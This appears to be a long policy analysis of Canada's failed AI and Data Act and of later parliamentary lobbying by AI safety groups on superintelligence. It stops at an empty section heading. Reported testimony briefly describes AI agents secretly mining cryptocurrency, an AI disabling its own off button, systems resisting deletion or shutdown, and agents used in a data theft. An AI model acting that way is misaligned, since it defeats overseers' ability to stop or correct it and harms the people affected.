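- required a human rights assessment for every AI system, in more depth where the risk was greater
- ended the exemption for private technology under the control of the security agencies
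- made a parliamentary committee review the act within a year of its start and every three years after that

The package shares more with the AIGS briefs than the two camps' public positions suggest. Both groups wanted the law to cover the security agencies and wanted Parliament, as well as the minister, to oversee the commissioner. Balsillie and colleagues also objected to defining high-impact systems by their intended uses alone, a complaint AIGS made in its second brief the same day.

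### What business wanted

Business groups mostly thought the amended bill was too strict. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that the list of high-impact uses would catch harmless products. One category covered biometric information used to judge a person's "behaviour or state of mind". The Chamber said this might include a smartwatch that responds to hand movements, since moving a hand is a kind of behaviour. Another category covered decisions about services, which could mean anything from legal advice to home repairs. The Chamber wanted the bill to list precisely the serious cases, such as credit, housing and criminal justice, and to leave out online content moderation, which it said no other country treated as high-impact.

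The Chamber also objected to the criminal penalties, which it said no other country had proposed for AI, and to the commissioner's power to enter company computers remotely. It agreed with the rights groups that the commissioner should be independent of ISED, but wanted the commissioner to have narrower powers.

Cohere's *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024) was friendlier to a law. Cohere accepted that Canada should regulate AI, but wanted most duties for general-purpose systems to apply only where there was a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It also wanted to move the duty to assess risks from a model's developer to the businesses using it. Because Cohere sells models to other businesses, this would have passed much of the work to its customers.

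The argument for doing so is reasonable for many risks. A developer can't know that a retailer will use its model to handle complaints or that a clinic will use it to summarise patients' notes, but the retailer and the clinic can. Cohere also cited studies which found that reducing bias in a base model doesn't reliably reduce it in products built on that model. But the argument doesn't work for the dangers that worried AIGS and Bengio. If a model can help someone write malicious software, the retailer has no way to test for that or fix it, and it can't stop a thief from copying the model from the developer's computers. The studies Cohere cited were about bias, so they offer little evidence about dangerous capabilities.

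The Chamber and Cohere both wanted Canada's rules to match those of its trading partners, which was hard because the partners disagreed with one another. According to Cohere's summary, the EU was about to impose binding duties, the UK preferred voluntary measures, the United States had an executive order about the most powerful models, and Australia planned to regulate only high-risk settings. A Canadian law no stricter than the most lenient of these would have imposed few requirements.

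### Whether a weak law is better than none

The safety advocates wanted to fix the bill and pass it, because they thought AI was advancing too fast to wait for a long consultation. When the last scheduled witnesses appeared on 14 February 2024, AIDA had been in Parliament for 20 months and still had most of its stages ahead. A new bill would probably have needed at least as long, on top of the consultation.

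The weakness in this reasoning is that passing AIDA wouldn't have brought its duties into force immediately. Officials still had to write the regulations, so even if the bill had passed at the end of 2024, many of the duties might not have applied until the end of 2026. Passing the bill quickly would have given Canada a regulator and legal powers, but little protection in the first two years without something like the immediate registry that Bengio had requested.

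Bianca Wylie, who works on public interest technology at the firm Digital Public, rejected the idea that any law was better than none. She told the committee, at the same hearing as Brandusescu, that nothing substantial would happen if the bill became law the next day, and that MPs would only be legitimising a bad process. She thought the harm from an AI system always depends on where people use it, so the ministers already responsible for cars, forestry or the environment should deal with AI in their own fields. That might be enough for a system that plans bus routes, but it's much less clear which of those ministers would examine a general-purpose model before its release.

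The critics' best evidence was in the other half of the same bill. Bill C-27 would have replaced the main parts of the federal law on how companies use personal data. Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada complained that the bill kept the vague language Canadians had lived with for 20 years under the existing law, Law360 reported. The Liberals' first attempt to replace that law had died when the 2021 election was called. So a poor law can last a long time in Canada, even when the government wants to change it. Still, companies had some privacy duties throughout those years, and would have had fewer if an earlier Parliament had held out for a better act.

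Both sides' fears were reasonable and could have been reconciled. The compulsory reviews that Balsillie and his co-signatories proposed would have made it harder for Parliament to leave a bad law unchanged, and Bengio's registry would have made the law useful sooner. A bill with both would have been considerably better than the one before the committee, though it would have done nothing for First Nations who had been left out from the start.

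The safety advocates' position helped the minister. When The Hill Times asked Champagne about calls to redraft AIDA, he pointed to witnesses such as Bengio, who had urged Parliament to act quickly. Balsillie told the same newspaper that industry was "gaslighting" Canadians about existential harms. He called those harms unquantifiable and said discrimination in housing and jobs was already well documented. He was right about the documented harms, but the industry briefs don't fit his accusation very well. The Chamber warned MPs against rushing, and Cohere asked for lighter duties on the most general models.

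### How the committee got stuck

The committee began clause-by-clause review of the bill on 8 April 2024, at its 116th meeting, according to the transcript and the dates in *Industry, Science and Technology Committee in 2024*, both on openparliament.ca. AIDA was Part 3 of the bill. Committees normally take clauses in order, so MPs had to finish the new privacy act in clause 2 first, and they did not get through it quickly enough to reach AIDA.

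On 6 May the committee was still debating how to define sensitive data, according to The Wire Report's *INDU committee stuck on amendments to 'sensitive data' in Digital Charter Act* (2024). By 27 May it had reached CPC-9, a Conservative amendment that would have let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties directly. The bill would have set up a tribunal to handle penalties and appeals in privacy cases, which the Conservatives thought would only add bureaucracy. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #125 for Industry, Science and Technology*, MPs spent part of that meeting arguing about whether to summon witnesses over conflicts of interest at Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federal fund for green technology companies.

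When the committee returned to the bill after the summer, on 19 September, it was still on CPC-9. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative, used the meeting to propose a study of a loan programme for young entrepreneurs. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois complained that such motions were clogging the agenda. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #134 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he said his party had always wanted to split the bill so that Parliament could pass it in pieces. His reason differed from that of the rights groups. He worried that federal privacy law no longer fitted with Quebec's, and that some other provinces were waiting for Ottawa before changing their own.

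Four days later, MPs agreed to give the bill two meetings, turn to a study of credit card fees that the New Democrat Brian Masse wanted, then return to the bill on 21 October and work on it without interruption. Rick Perkins, a Conservative, added an exception that let the committee interrupt that work, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024).

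The second of the two meetings, on 26 September, lasted an hour and three quarters, but the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology spent less than five minutes of it on CPC-9, according to the times marked in the transcript. The chair welcomed the ISED officials who had come to explain the bill, but said he had little hope that anyone would question them. Masse suggested waiting because the government had promised to return with a new position on the tribunal. Perkins then moved a motion about electric car factories, and the chair let the officials leave.

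Champagne had accused the opposition of slowing the bill. Perkins moved that the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology reply that the minister had let the bill wait a year before second reading, and that Liberal MPs had filibustered five of the ten meetings on its clauses to block changes the Privacy Commissioner wanted. Perkins withdrew the motion after a debate, so the committee never endorsed his account. It did agree to send Champagne a letter asking him to be more careful when discussing its work in public.

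The committee met 13 more times between 21 October and 12 December. It hadn't sent the bill back to the House when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, and the whole of Bill C-27 died with the session.

### Why the bill died

Prorogation was the immediate cause of the bill's death, but it doesn't explain why a bill introduced in June 2022 was still in its first committee two and a half years later. Even if Trudeau had stayed, MPs would have had to finish the privacy act, then the tribunal, then AIDA. The bill would then have needed to pass two more stages in the House and all of its stages in the Senate.

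The delay in committee did more harm to the bill, and every party shared the blame for it. Conservative motions took up a great deal of time, but the Liberals hadn't settled their own position on the tribunal by late September, and MPs from every party accepted a timetable that put credit cards ahead of the bill. The government also added to the delay by publishing its main amendments 17 months after it introduced the bill.

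This delay was fatal for AIDA because AI and privacy were in the same bill. The rights groups had argued that AIDA was taking time away from the privacy reforms, and that was probably true while the committee was hearing witnesses. But once MPs began to go through the clauses, a dispute over a privacy tribunal held up AIDA. If Champagne had split the bill in April 2024, the privacy part might still have stalled, but AIDA could have had its own hearings and perhaps its own vote.

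It's harder to find evidence that opposition to AIDA killed it. After the April letter, ISED told a reporter that it would move quickly to write the regulations once the bill became law, and that the 2024 budget had proposed $5.1 million for the commissioner's office, according to Future of Good's *Human and civil rights groups call for withdrawal of Canada's AI legislation*. The department didn't seem to be preparing to give up on the bill. The critics hadn't clearly won over the committee either. The Liberals cast five of the eleven votes there in September 2024, so they needed only the Bloc or the New Democrats to pass AIDA's clauses. At Brandusescu's hearing, one MP had said that the Liberals and the Bloc might push it through together.

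The critics may still have had some effect. Rights groups, First Nations and the Chamber of Commerce were all unhappy, and the few people who wanted AIDA passed quickly were mostly researchers, so MPs risked little anger from outside Parliament by letting the bill stall. But the surviving record of the clause-by-clause meetings shows MPs arguing over privacy penalties, a green technology fund and electric cars.

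## AI Governance and Safety Canada after the bill

AIDA died in January 2025, leaving AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS) without a bill to amend. The group had very little money and one full-time worker, its founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié. Over the next 14 months he tried to make AI an election issue, failed, ran out of money, and then got more attention from MPs than the group had ever had. Most of what is known about events inside the group comes from an account he published in 2026, partly to attract donors and volunteers, so it needs checking against other records where they exist.

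### A lobby group with one employee

Tessari L'Allié began in the summer of 2022 with a one-year grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, to bring together the few dozen Canadians already interested in AI safety. When he and Mario Gibney set up AIGS the following spring, they ruled out grants from the usual funders of AI safety work. Those funders were American, and a minister who disliked the group's advice could have dismissed it as foreign interference. The funders were also charities, which the law allows to support only limited political activity, and AIGS existed mainly to influence the federal government.

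This choice protected the group's credibility but kept it short of money. Two large donors showed interest in the summer of 2023 and then gave nothing, so AIGS ended its contracts with two part-time helpers and Gibney stepped back. Tessari L'Allié did the work on AIDA unpaid and went into debt. In 2024 he spent five months on a pilot for a series of public events about AI. Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, but it attracted no major sponsor. Two new donors then gave just enough to keep him on full-time.

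The limits on charities hurt AIGS again in mid-2025, when funders rejected several important grant applications, largely because the group could seek funding only for its non-political work. On 1 September its bank account was empty, it owed a supplier $4,000, and Tessari L'Allié had reached the limit on all three of his credit cards. A fundraising email brought in $20,000 the next day, and another $20,000 followed within weeks. AIGS finished 2025 with about 80,000 Canadian dollars in revenue, double the 2024 figure, and received half of it after 1 September. By the time Tessari L'Allié wrote his account, the group had earned or received pledges of $150,000 for 2026.

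That still wasn't enough to hire a team. More than 700 people had signed up to volunteer, but even the best of them could give only a few hours a week, and they were spread across five time zones. When Tessari L'Allié broke his leg or his chronic illness flared up, most of the lobbying slowed down.

### The Coalition for Responsible AI

By September 2024, Tessari L'Allié had decided that policy papers alone were too easy for a government to ignore. Polls pointed to a Conservative victory in an election expected in autumn 2025, and he didn't think either Trudeau or the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, would act on arguments without public pressure. He also thought the election might be the last federal one before someone built superintelligence. So AIGS planned the Coalition for Responsible AI, a publicity campaign meant to bring worried Canadians together, attract news coverage and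 donors, and force politicians to talk about the subject.

According to AIGS Canada's *News*, the coalition launched on 30 January 2025, more than three weeks after Trudeau announced that he would resign. Mark Carney replaced him and called an early election, which cut the group's preparation time from ten months to three. The campaign focused on who could best stand up to Donald Trump, who had just returned to the White House, and even the cost of living got less attention than usual.

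Tessari L'Allié also blames the communications firm he relied on, which got little coverage, especially in English. He admits that he underperformed too, because he was running everything else at the same time. He writes that the coalition failed to get public attention, but AIGS Canada's website lists it as "on pause" while the group works on other projects. A volunteer is now preparing to relaunch it.

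Trump and the early election would have hurt any campaign about AI. But seven more months probably wouldn't have made this one succeed, since AIGS had received only about $40,000 in 2024 and would still have had one employee.

### A plan for a new prime minister

Carney's arrival changed the group's strategy. Tessari L'Allié judged from Carney's career and his book *Values* that the new prime minister cared more about arguments than about public opinion. A good plan, passed on by advisers he trusted, might therefore work better than a publicity campaign. Tessari L'Allié (2025), in *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, asked the federal government to do four things by the end of September 2026:

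- set up a permanent task force on artificial general intelligence (AGI), chaired by the prime minister and involving key ministers, opposition leaders and provincial premiers
- start global talks on AGI, host a summit by early 2026 and pay for research on how to govern it
- prepare the country for the effects, for example by protecting critical infrastructure, planning for a loss of income tax, requiring labels on AI content and banning "unacceptable capabilities"
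- consult the public across Canada on the main decisions about AGI

He used "AGI" to mean the first systems able to match or outcompete people in the real world. He wrote that leading companies could build them in one to three years, and that governments might have less than 18 months to put global solutions in place. He argued that a country that paused development alone would be at the mercy of those that didn't, so every responsible approach needs an international deal. He thought Canada could broker one because it has a good reputation and is unlikely to build AGI first.

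Because Canada is unlikely to build AGI, it also has little to offer the United States or China in exchange for restraint. Tessari L'Allié answers that both countries risk losing control of what they build and face mass unemployment, so they may sign a treaty once a crisis frightens them. This assumes that a crisis will come that is bad enough to change their minds but still leaves time to act. If the first serious loss of control were permanent, which is what he fears most, having a treaty ready to sign wouldn't help.

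The paper came out during a consultation that the government had called at short notice. Evan Solomon, the new minister for AI, had appointed a 26-member task force to run a 30-day national consultation and had promised a new AI strategy by the end of 2025, according to the Canadian Internet Society (2025). ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* confirms that the consultation took place in October. AIGS Canada (2025) announced the white paper on 21 October, with at most about ten days left. Tessari L'Allié describes the timing as lucky, because he had drafted the paper over the summer and had a finished plan to offer while the government was asking for ideas. The government missed its deadline and published the strategy in June 2026 (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

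The September donations also paid for a part-time coordinator, who made sure that hundreds of emails and reminders reached the relevant MPs. By Tessari L'Allié's count, this led to dozens of meetings with MPs, which led to six invitations to testify before committees. The meetings were private, so their number rests mostly on his word, but a former adviser to a senator replied to his account that they had come across the group's work in their job.

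Parliamentary transcripts confirm that he testified to the House ethics committee on 26 January 2026 and the industry committee on 9 March. The group's own news list also includes his testimony to the heritage committee on AI and the creative industries, in an item dated 27 October 2025. That was six days after the white paper came out, so the paper probably had little to do with the invitation.

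The outreach didn't put AI on the committees' agendas either. The ethics committee adopted the motion for its study on 17 September, before the paper existed, and a Bloc Québécois MP proposed the industry committee's study. The emails and meetings more plausibly helped MPs think of Tessari L'Allié when they were choosing witnesses.

### An hour with the ethics committee

Tessari L'Allié testified at the 24th meeting of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. He was the only witness for the first hour because bad roads had delayed the other. He presented the four recommendations and warned that, with AI smarter than humans, "we may not get a second chance". The transcript shows that some of the MPs had read his paper. Leslie Church, a Liberal, asked what he meant by unacceptable capabilities. He gave much the same list as the group's first AIDA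 brief, including systems that refuse to shut down.

Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked for evidence that would justify urgent action and asked how MPs could avoid making policy out of fear. Tessari L'Allié conceded that present harms, such as scams and chatbots that had talked teenagers into suicide, didn't alone justify a response by the whole government. He said they mattered because of where the technology was heading. Barrett ended by suggesting that Parliament might have to deal with the present harms first.

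Most of his colleagues seemed to agree, judging by their questions, which covered AI companions for children, deepfakes, job losses, data centres' water use, and Canada's dependence on American computing. Tessari L'Allié answered them all patiently, but each answer took time from the hour he had for superintelligence.

Luc Thériault of the Bloc pursued the white paper's argument furthest. He asked whether defending against ever more powerful systems was a losing strategy, and then why Canada shouldn't simply negotiate a global ban. Tessari L'Allié agreed that defences would eventually fail and that a global agreement could at least provide a pause. He said the government would send in the police if companies in downtown Montreal were building a nuclear technology that endangered everyone around them.

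Thériault also asked about the 18 months. Tessari L'Allié replied that nobody knew. He said there might be 20 years, or a laboratory might reveal something close to superintelligence the next day, though it probably wouldn't. He argued that a responsible government prepares for the earliest plausible date. That is a good argument for starting talks, which would do little harm if he is wrong. It's a weaker argument for putting off other government business, as his first recommendation might require, because the delay would do considerable harm if AGI were decades away.

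He was cautious about domestic law. He told Gurbux Saini, a Liberal, that the white paper didn't openly call for much new regulation because software is hard to monitor and a good rule could be out of date within a month. He advised MPs to start with simple measures, such as banning deepfakes and requiring labels, and to give existing regulators more money and power.

### A moratorium on AI agents

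Six weeks later, at the industry committee's 27th meeting, he asked for something much more drastic. He said the capabilities AIGS had wanted to ban under AIDA now existed in AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. He said hackers had used one, Claude Code, to steal data on more than 100 million people from Mexican government systems. He also said an agent built by the Chinese company Alibaba had secretly mined cryptocurrency after its engineers gave it an unrelated task.

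According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, he called for "an immediate moratorium on the latest generation of AI agents". He added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said they would pause development if other companies did too. He also wanted the government to work with AI companies, data centres and internet providers to find out which agents were running in Canada, and to plan for shutting down dangerous ones.

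He didn't explain how Canada would keep people from using agents that foreign companies supply over the internet. His January warning about how hard it is to monitor software applies here too. No MP asked him about the moratorium.

They were more interested in how agents worked and what the government should do to prepare. Raquel Dancho, a Conservative, asked what had changed in recent weeks, and he said AI had gone from talking to acting. When she asked about the task force chaired by the prime minister, he replied that there was a legitimate case that AI was "a bigger deal than COVID", and that it would disrupt every subject the government worked on. She asked another witness, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, for the best argument in favour of the task force, and he said he hadn't thought much about it.

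Michael Ma, a Liberal, asked whether current laws and programmes protected hospitals and other critical services well enough. Tessari L'Allié said they didn't, in Canada or anywhere else, and supported the government's cybersecurity bill, C-8, as a start. Michael Guglielmin, a Conservative, asked how AI agents changed cyberattacks and how worrying it was that some could alter themselves to avoid deletion. Tessari L'Allié answered the second question by describing a Palisade Research experiment in which an AI system controlling a robot dog rewrote its code so that the off button no longer worked.

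Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc called the government's consultations on its strategy inadequate and asked how to improve the national conversation on AI. AIGS had recommended such a conversation in every white paper since 2023, but Tessari L'Allié now wanted it to be mainly about jobs. He said the government would have to act first on safety and explain later, and gave speed as the reason. In October, however, he had written that the decision to pursue AGI should involve extensive public consultation. Ste-Marie also proposed a special House committee to follow AI, and Tessari L'Allié agreed.

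### Did the government take its advice?

AIGS says the government adopted the top recommendation from each of the group's 2023 and 2024 white papers. Both recommendations concerned how the government organises its own work on AI. Tessari L'Allié adds that few other organisations were asking for them.

AIGS Canada released the first paper in 2023. The paper's top recommendation, as summarised in AI Governance Tracker's *Governing AI*, was a central AI agency, a team of experts inside the Privy Council Office. The team would follow developments, inform leaders, talk to the provinces and coordinate federal departments. AIGS thought ISED lacked the incentives to balance all the issues.

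At the end of July 2024, the government created something similar when it made Mark Schaan deputy secretary to the cabinet for AI and set up an AI Secretariat in the Privy Council Office. The location matches exactly, but the purpose only in part. In Global Government Forum's *Boosting productivity with AI* (2025), Schaan listed five areas of work, starting with AI adoption and productivity and including safety and international cooperation. He came straight from a senior post at ISED (Hemmadi, 2024, *Innovation department's top AI official elevated to new role in Privy Council*), so the new office brought in little outside perspective.

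Few others seem to have asked for a coordinating team beside the prime minister. Public Policy Forum's *Governing AI* had instead proposed two new federal bodies, a council on risk governance and an agency to assess the impact of AI. This is the better of the group's two claims, but officials could have thought of the idea themselves, since governments often put a coordinating office in the Privy Council Office when a subject affects many departments.

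By the time Schaan started, AIGS had moved on to asking for a full ministry. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the 2024 paper, the ministry would give AI a voice in cabinet, house the regulators and end ISED's conflict between promoting and regulating the industry. On 13 May 2025 Carney made Solomon the first minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. The appointment gave AI a voice in cabinet but did little else that AIGS had asked for. AIGS calls the new post a ministry, but Solomon has no separate department. ISED supports him, so its conflict remains.

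Another, simpler reason for the appointment was Carney's economic strategy. During the campaign he had called AI a key pillar of his plan, Queen's University's *Available Expert* (2025) notes, and Geist (2025), in *Solomon's Choice*, saw the new post as a sign of that strategy. The Hill Times column *Digital is the future, and Carney should name a minister* argued for a similar post, a minister for digital sovereignty, because responsibility was scattered across departments. OpenMedia, one of the groups that had fought AIDA, welcomed the "space" that the appointment put between AI and ISED, The Hill Times reported.

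Each white paper made five recommendations, and the two that AIGS counts as successes were among the cheapest. Both papers also asked for an improved AIDA, a national conversation, and more than $500 million for research on safety and governance. AIDA died, and in 2026 Tessari L'Allié was still telling MPs that most of the work was still to be done. At the March hearing, Ste-Marie read out a list that began with a central AI agency, but Tessari L'Allié's "baby steps" answer didn't mention the secretariat.

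The deadline in the 2025 white paper passed on 30 September 2026. Two days later Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which ISED describes as a source of independent, practical advice on Canada's AI transformation. AIGS had asked for ministers, opposition leaders and premiers to plan for AGI together under the prime minister, so the council is hard to count as a third success.

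## ControlAI's briefings of Canadian MPs and senators

Samuel Buteau, ControlAI's only employee in Canada as of March 2026, briefed MPs and senators at a much faster rate than Tessari L'Allié, who was arranging meetings for AIGS during the same period. Buteau had over ten years' experience in AI research and had been a senior AI safety scientist at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where he worked with Yoshua Bengio. He also made a simpler request than AIGS did, asking that Canada help negotiate an international ban on superintelligence.

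### How the briefings work

ControlAI developed its method in the United Kingdom. Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the group and came up with the plan, explains the reasoning in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026). He argues that most policymakers have never heard that AI could cause human extinction, while most AI policy organisations act as if policymakers had heard this and weren't persuaded. If he is right, a campaign mainly needs to meet with many policymakers.

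ControlAI is copying its British campaign in Canada, Germany and the United States, writes Andrea Miotti (2026), its founder and chief executive. The British campaign began by contacting every legislator without an introduction. Legislators who agree to meet hear about the extinction risk from superintelligence and the coalition of countries that ControlAI thinks could prevent anyone from building it. Miotti says many had never heard of the risk before.

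Buteau apparently keeps to the subject of extinction. The researcher abramdemski, who posts on the discussion site LessWrong and talks with Buteau regularly, says Buteau has worked to persuade a politician not to confuse extinction with other AI issues. abramdemski supports the campaign, so he isn't neutral. But Buteau would have good reason to do this, since an MP who joined the campaign because of deepfakes might be satisfied with a law on deepfakes.

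ControlAI then asks the legislator to support a written statement in public. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI's paper on its British campaign from September 2024, calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal". A public stance is also meant to show legislators who are privately worried that others are too. Of the first 140 British briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 were with staff alone. Two people from ControlAI usually attended, which Buteau can't easily arrange in Canada.

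ControlAI often meets the same legislator more than once. Lobbying records republished on Lobbied's page *Samuel Buteau* show that Buteau contacted the Liberal MPs Jonathan Wilkinson, on 9 and 25 March 2026, and Steven Guilbeault, on 25 March and 28 May. Both had signed on as supporters by 3 June. Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal on the ethics committee, also had two contacts with Buteau, in February and March, but was not on the list of supporters that day.

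### A quarter of Parliament

ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. That is about 27% of Parliament's 343 MPs and 105 senators. The page with this figure is undated, but it mentions testimony to the House industry committee, and AI Governance Tracker lists ControlAI as a witness at that committee's last meeting on AI before 4 June 2026. The briefings therefore seem to have begun around the summer of 2025.

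Most of the briefings took place after the new year. Miotti wrote in March that the number of legislators briefed in Canada and Germany together had risen from about 50 to more than 100 over the previous two months. So even if all of the first 50 were Canadian, Buteau must have briefed about 70 more by June.

ControlAI says he briefed 34 legislators in February alone. The lobbying records make this plausible but don't confirm the exact number. Lobbied lists 27 people he contacted that month, seven of them on 24 February, and shows contacts on three other days without giving names. A few of the 27 may have been staff.

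This is impressive for one person, but it measures effort rather than influence. Signatures on the public statement are a better measure of influence, because a legislator can attend a briefing without taking a position.

### The statement of June 2026

ControlAI published its Canadian *Campaign Statement* in the days before the government released its AI strategy on 4 June. The statement says that many AI systems are benign but that superintelligent AI is not, and that protecting Canadians from its development "must be a national security priority". ControlAI asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence, under which countries would promise not to build it and have some way of checking on one another.

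The statement doesn't explain what inspectors would check or which countries would have to join before the ban took effect. It defines superintelligent AI as systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Hardly anyone wants such systems, so the statement is easy to sign. But the definition would be difficult to use in a treaty, because a company could say that its new model will be extremely capable and won't do any of those things.

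The copy of the list from 3 June has 13 entries:

- three Liberal MPs: Judy Sgro, Wilkinson and Guilbeault
- four Conservative MPs: William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall and Arnold Viersen
- Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, an independent MP
- four senators: Colin Deacon, Tony Loffreda, Kim Pate and Mary Jane McCallum
- Martin Champoux, on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs

Nine of the twelve people who signed only for themselves appear by name in the lobbying records between February and May, so at least those nine signatures probably resulted from meetings.

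The last entry, for the Bloc, makes the total unclear. abramdemski writes that 33 politicians backed the statement. If he was counting the same list, the Bloc entry stands for 21 people, about the size of the party's group in the House. Supporters would then equal about 28% of the 120 legislators briefed, compared with about 11% if only the people named are counted.

The lower figure is the better measure of how often a briefing persuades someone, because some Bloc MPs may have supported the statement without being briefed. The higher figure is still useful for measuring political support. A party that signs as a group has taken a position, and its MPs would have to explain themselves if they later voted against it.

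ControlAI reports that about half of the British legislators it briefs support its campaign. Even the generous estimate for Canada is well below that. But the British campaign began about a year earlier, and its supporters recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security, while the Canadian statement also commits its supporters to a ban.

AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* names three more senators as supporters, Paulette Senior, Judy A. White and Jim Quinn. Buteau had contacted Senior on 4 June. The tracker also lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, among the experts who endorsed the campaign.

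The campaign's weakness is its low support in the governing Liberal Party, where only three of 174 MPs had signed by 3 June. All three have been cabinet ministers, so they know how to get a minister's attention, but none can start treaty talks.

### Hearings on superintelligence

By then, MPs had heard much of the argument in public. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the House ethics committee's study of AI included an unusually high number of witnesses who think superintelligence could kill everyone.

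Malo Bourgon, who appeared first, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem since 2000. He was followed by Connor Leahy and Alfour of Conjecture, a safety research firm. Leahy also advises ControlAI. According to the transcripts of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics and openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, the main witnesses on superintelligence asked for rather different things:

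| Witness | Date | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon, MIRI | 26 November 2025 | Say publicly that the race is too dangerous, start an international discussion, question the heads of AI companies under oath |
| Connor Leahy, Conjecture | 1 December 2025 | Recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, ban its development in Canada, negotiate a global ban |
| Gabriel Alfour, Conjecture | 1 December 2025 | Halt development at home, agree with other countries to monitor the technology that leads to it |
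| David Krueger, University of Montreal | 2 February 2026 | Make slowing or pausing AI development the top priority of foreign policy |
| Anthony Aguirre, Future of Life Institute | 2 February 2026 | Ban superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and has public support, clarify who is liable for AI |
| Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | 2 February 2026 | Make companies prove that products are safe before selling them, as drug companies must |

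Miotti testified on 26 January, the same day as Tessari L'Allié. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* also lists Étienne Brisson of The Human Line Project and an AI researcher named Adler.

Bourgon's most practical idea was what MIRI calls an "off-switch". He wanted countries to build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop the most advanced AI development, even if they weren't yet willing to use them. This would suit a government that takes the risk seriously but isn't convinced, because it wouldn't have to stop anything now.

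Leahy saw value in the idea, mostly for political reasons. He once asked someone at a large technology company whether it could shut down all its servers, and was told it couldn't because nobody knew where they all were. But he warned against waiting for a superintelligent system to appear before using the switch, because he thought the system's makers might not recognise it until it was too late.

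That is why he and Alfour wanted to control what they called precursors, including large data centres, advanced chips and AI systems that can improve other AI systems without human help. Alfour proposed a kill switch in every data centre and limits on publishing models for anyone to download. He admitted that the list would keep changing, because superintelligence gets easier to build as the technology improves.

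Krueger pointed out that governments could restrict the supply of advanced AI chips, which may be an easier part of the problem because very few factories make them. He was prepared to get rid of the chips and the factories altogether if nothing else worked. A treaty based on chips would give inspectors something to count, which ControlAI's definition of superintelligence doesn't. But Canada doesn't control those factories, so it would have to persuade the countries that do.

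### What MPs asked

Several members asked what would happen if other countries refused to stop. Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked whether Canada would just watch while Russia or China carried on, and whether it could use AI to defend itself against theirs. Alfour replied that nobody benefits from building a superintelligence, because its makers couldn't control it either. He conceded that countries do gain from more powerful AI short of superintelligence, so there is a real race up to that point.

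His answer works only if governments agree that superintelligence can't be controlled. A government that expects to control it has good reason to keep going. Leahy's warning makes this worse, because a country might cross the line while believing it is still in the profitable part of the race. The two men gave MPs a strong reason to want a treaty, but they also unintentionally explained why countries might break one.

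Sari asked whether "halt" meant stopping people from using AI or stopping companies from developing it. He pointed out that most of the systems Canadians use come from abroad and that software crosses borders more easily than nuclear weapons do. Leahy agreed that controlling software is harder than controlling uranium, which is bulky and needs centrifuges that are hard to hide. He said he enjoyed many current AI products and wanted to stop only the development of superintelligence.

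Antoine Guilmain, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer who testified with Bourgon, made the most direct criticism. He said he couldn't define superintelligence and questioned a moratorium on something nobody could define. He would rather start with the systems people already use, especially in hiring, justice and biometric identification. Bourgon replied that the world is "allowed to have many problems at once".

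Bourgon was right that Parliament can work on both, but he didn't answer the point about definitions. Leahy gave a definition five days later, describing AI that is more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks and capable of acting beyond human control. Lawyers would still have to decide which tasks are relevant and how to test for control before anyone has built the system.

Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, divided people into "doomers", realists and enthusiasts, and put Bourgon in the first group. He said scientists had once claimed that travelling by car at 100 kilometres an hour would kill a person. Bourgon accepted that many past warnings about technology were wrong, but said that those about nuclear weapons were right. The nuclear comparison shows only that some warnings deserve attention. Bourgon argued more convincingly that AI able to do our thinking could also automate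 inventing and automating everything else, which earlier machines couldn't do.

Luc Thériault of the Bloc was the most sympathetic member. He complained on 1 December that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, didn't want to meet the committee. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative, quoted Solomon's promise to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and asked the witnesses to respond. Leahy said neglecting people's welfare could make money in the short term, and gave deregulating Ponzi schemes as an example.

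Solomon appeared before a different House committee on 2 February, the day Krueger, Aguirre and Tegmark testified. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) reports that he promised a strategy based on "AI for all" and said the technology would work for people "responsibly, reliably and safely". In his testimony, Krueger told MPs that superintelligence might be about five years away and that nobody knew how to build it safely.

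ControlAI also testified before two Senate committees, on human rights and on transport and communications. The human rights committee studied AI between February and May 2026 and has since published its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. According to the executive summary, the study was about human rights and economic security. The committee found that AI's overall effect on jobs was still unclear, and that AI might deepen inequality and leave fewer entry-level jobs for young people. Its concerns about workplace surveillance and algorithmic discrimination are closer to those of the rights groups than to ControlAI's.

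### Whether ControlAI caused the hearings

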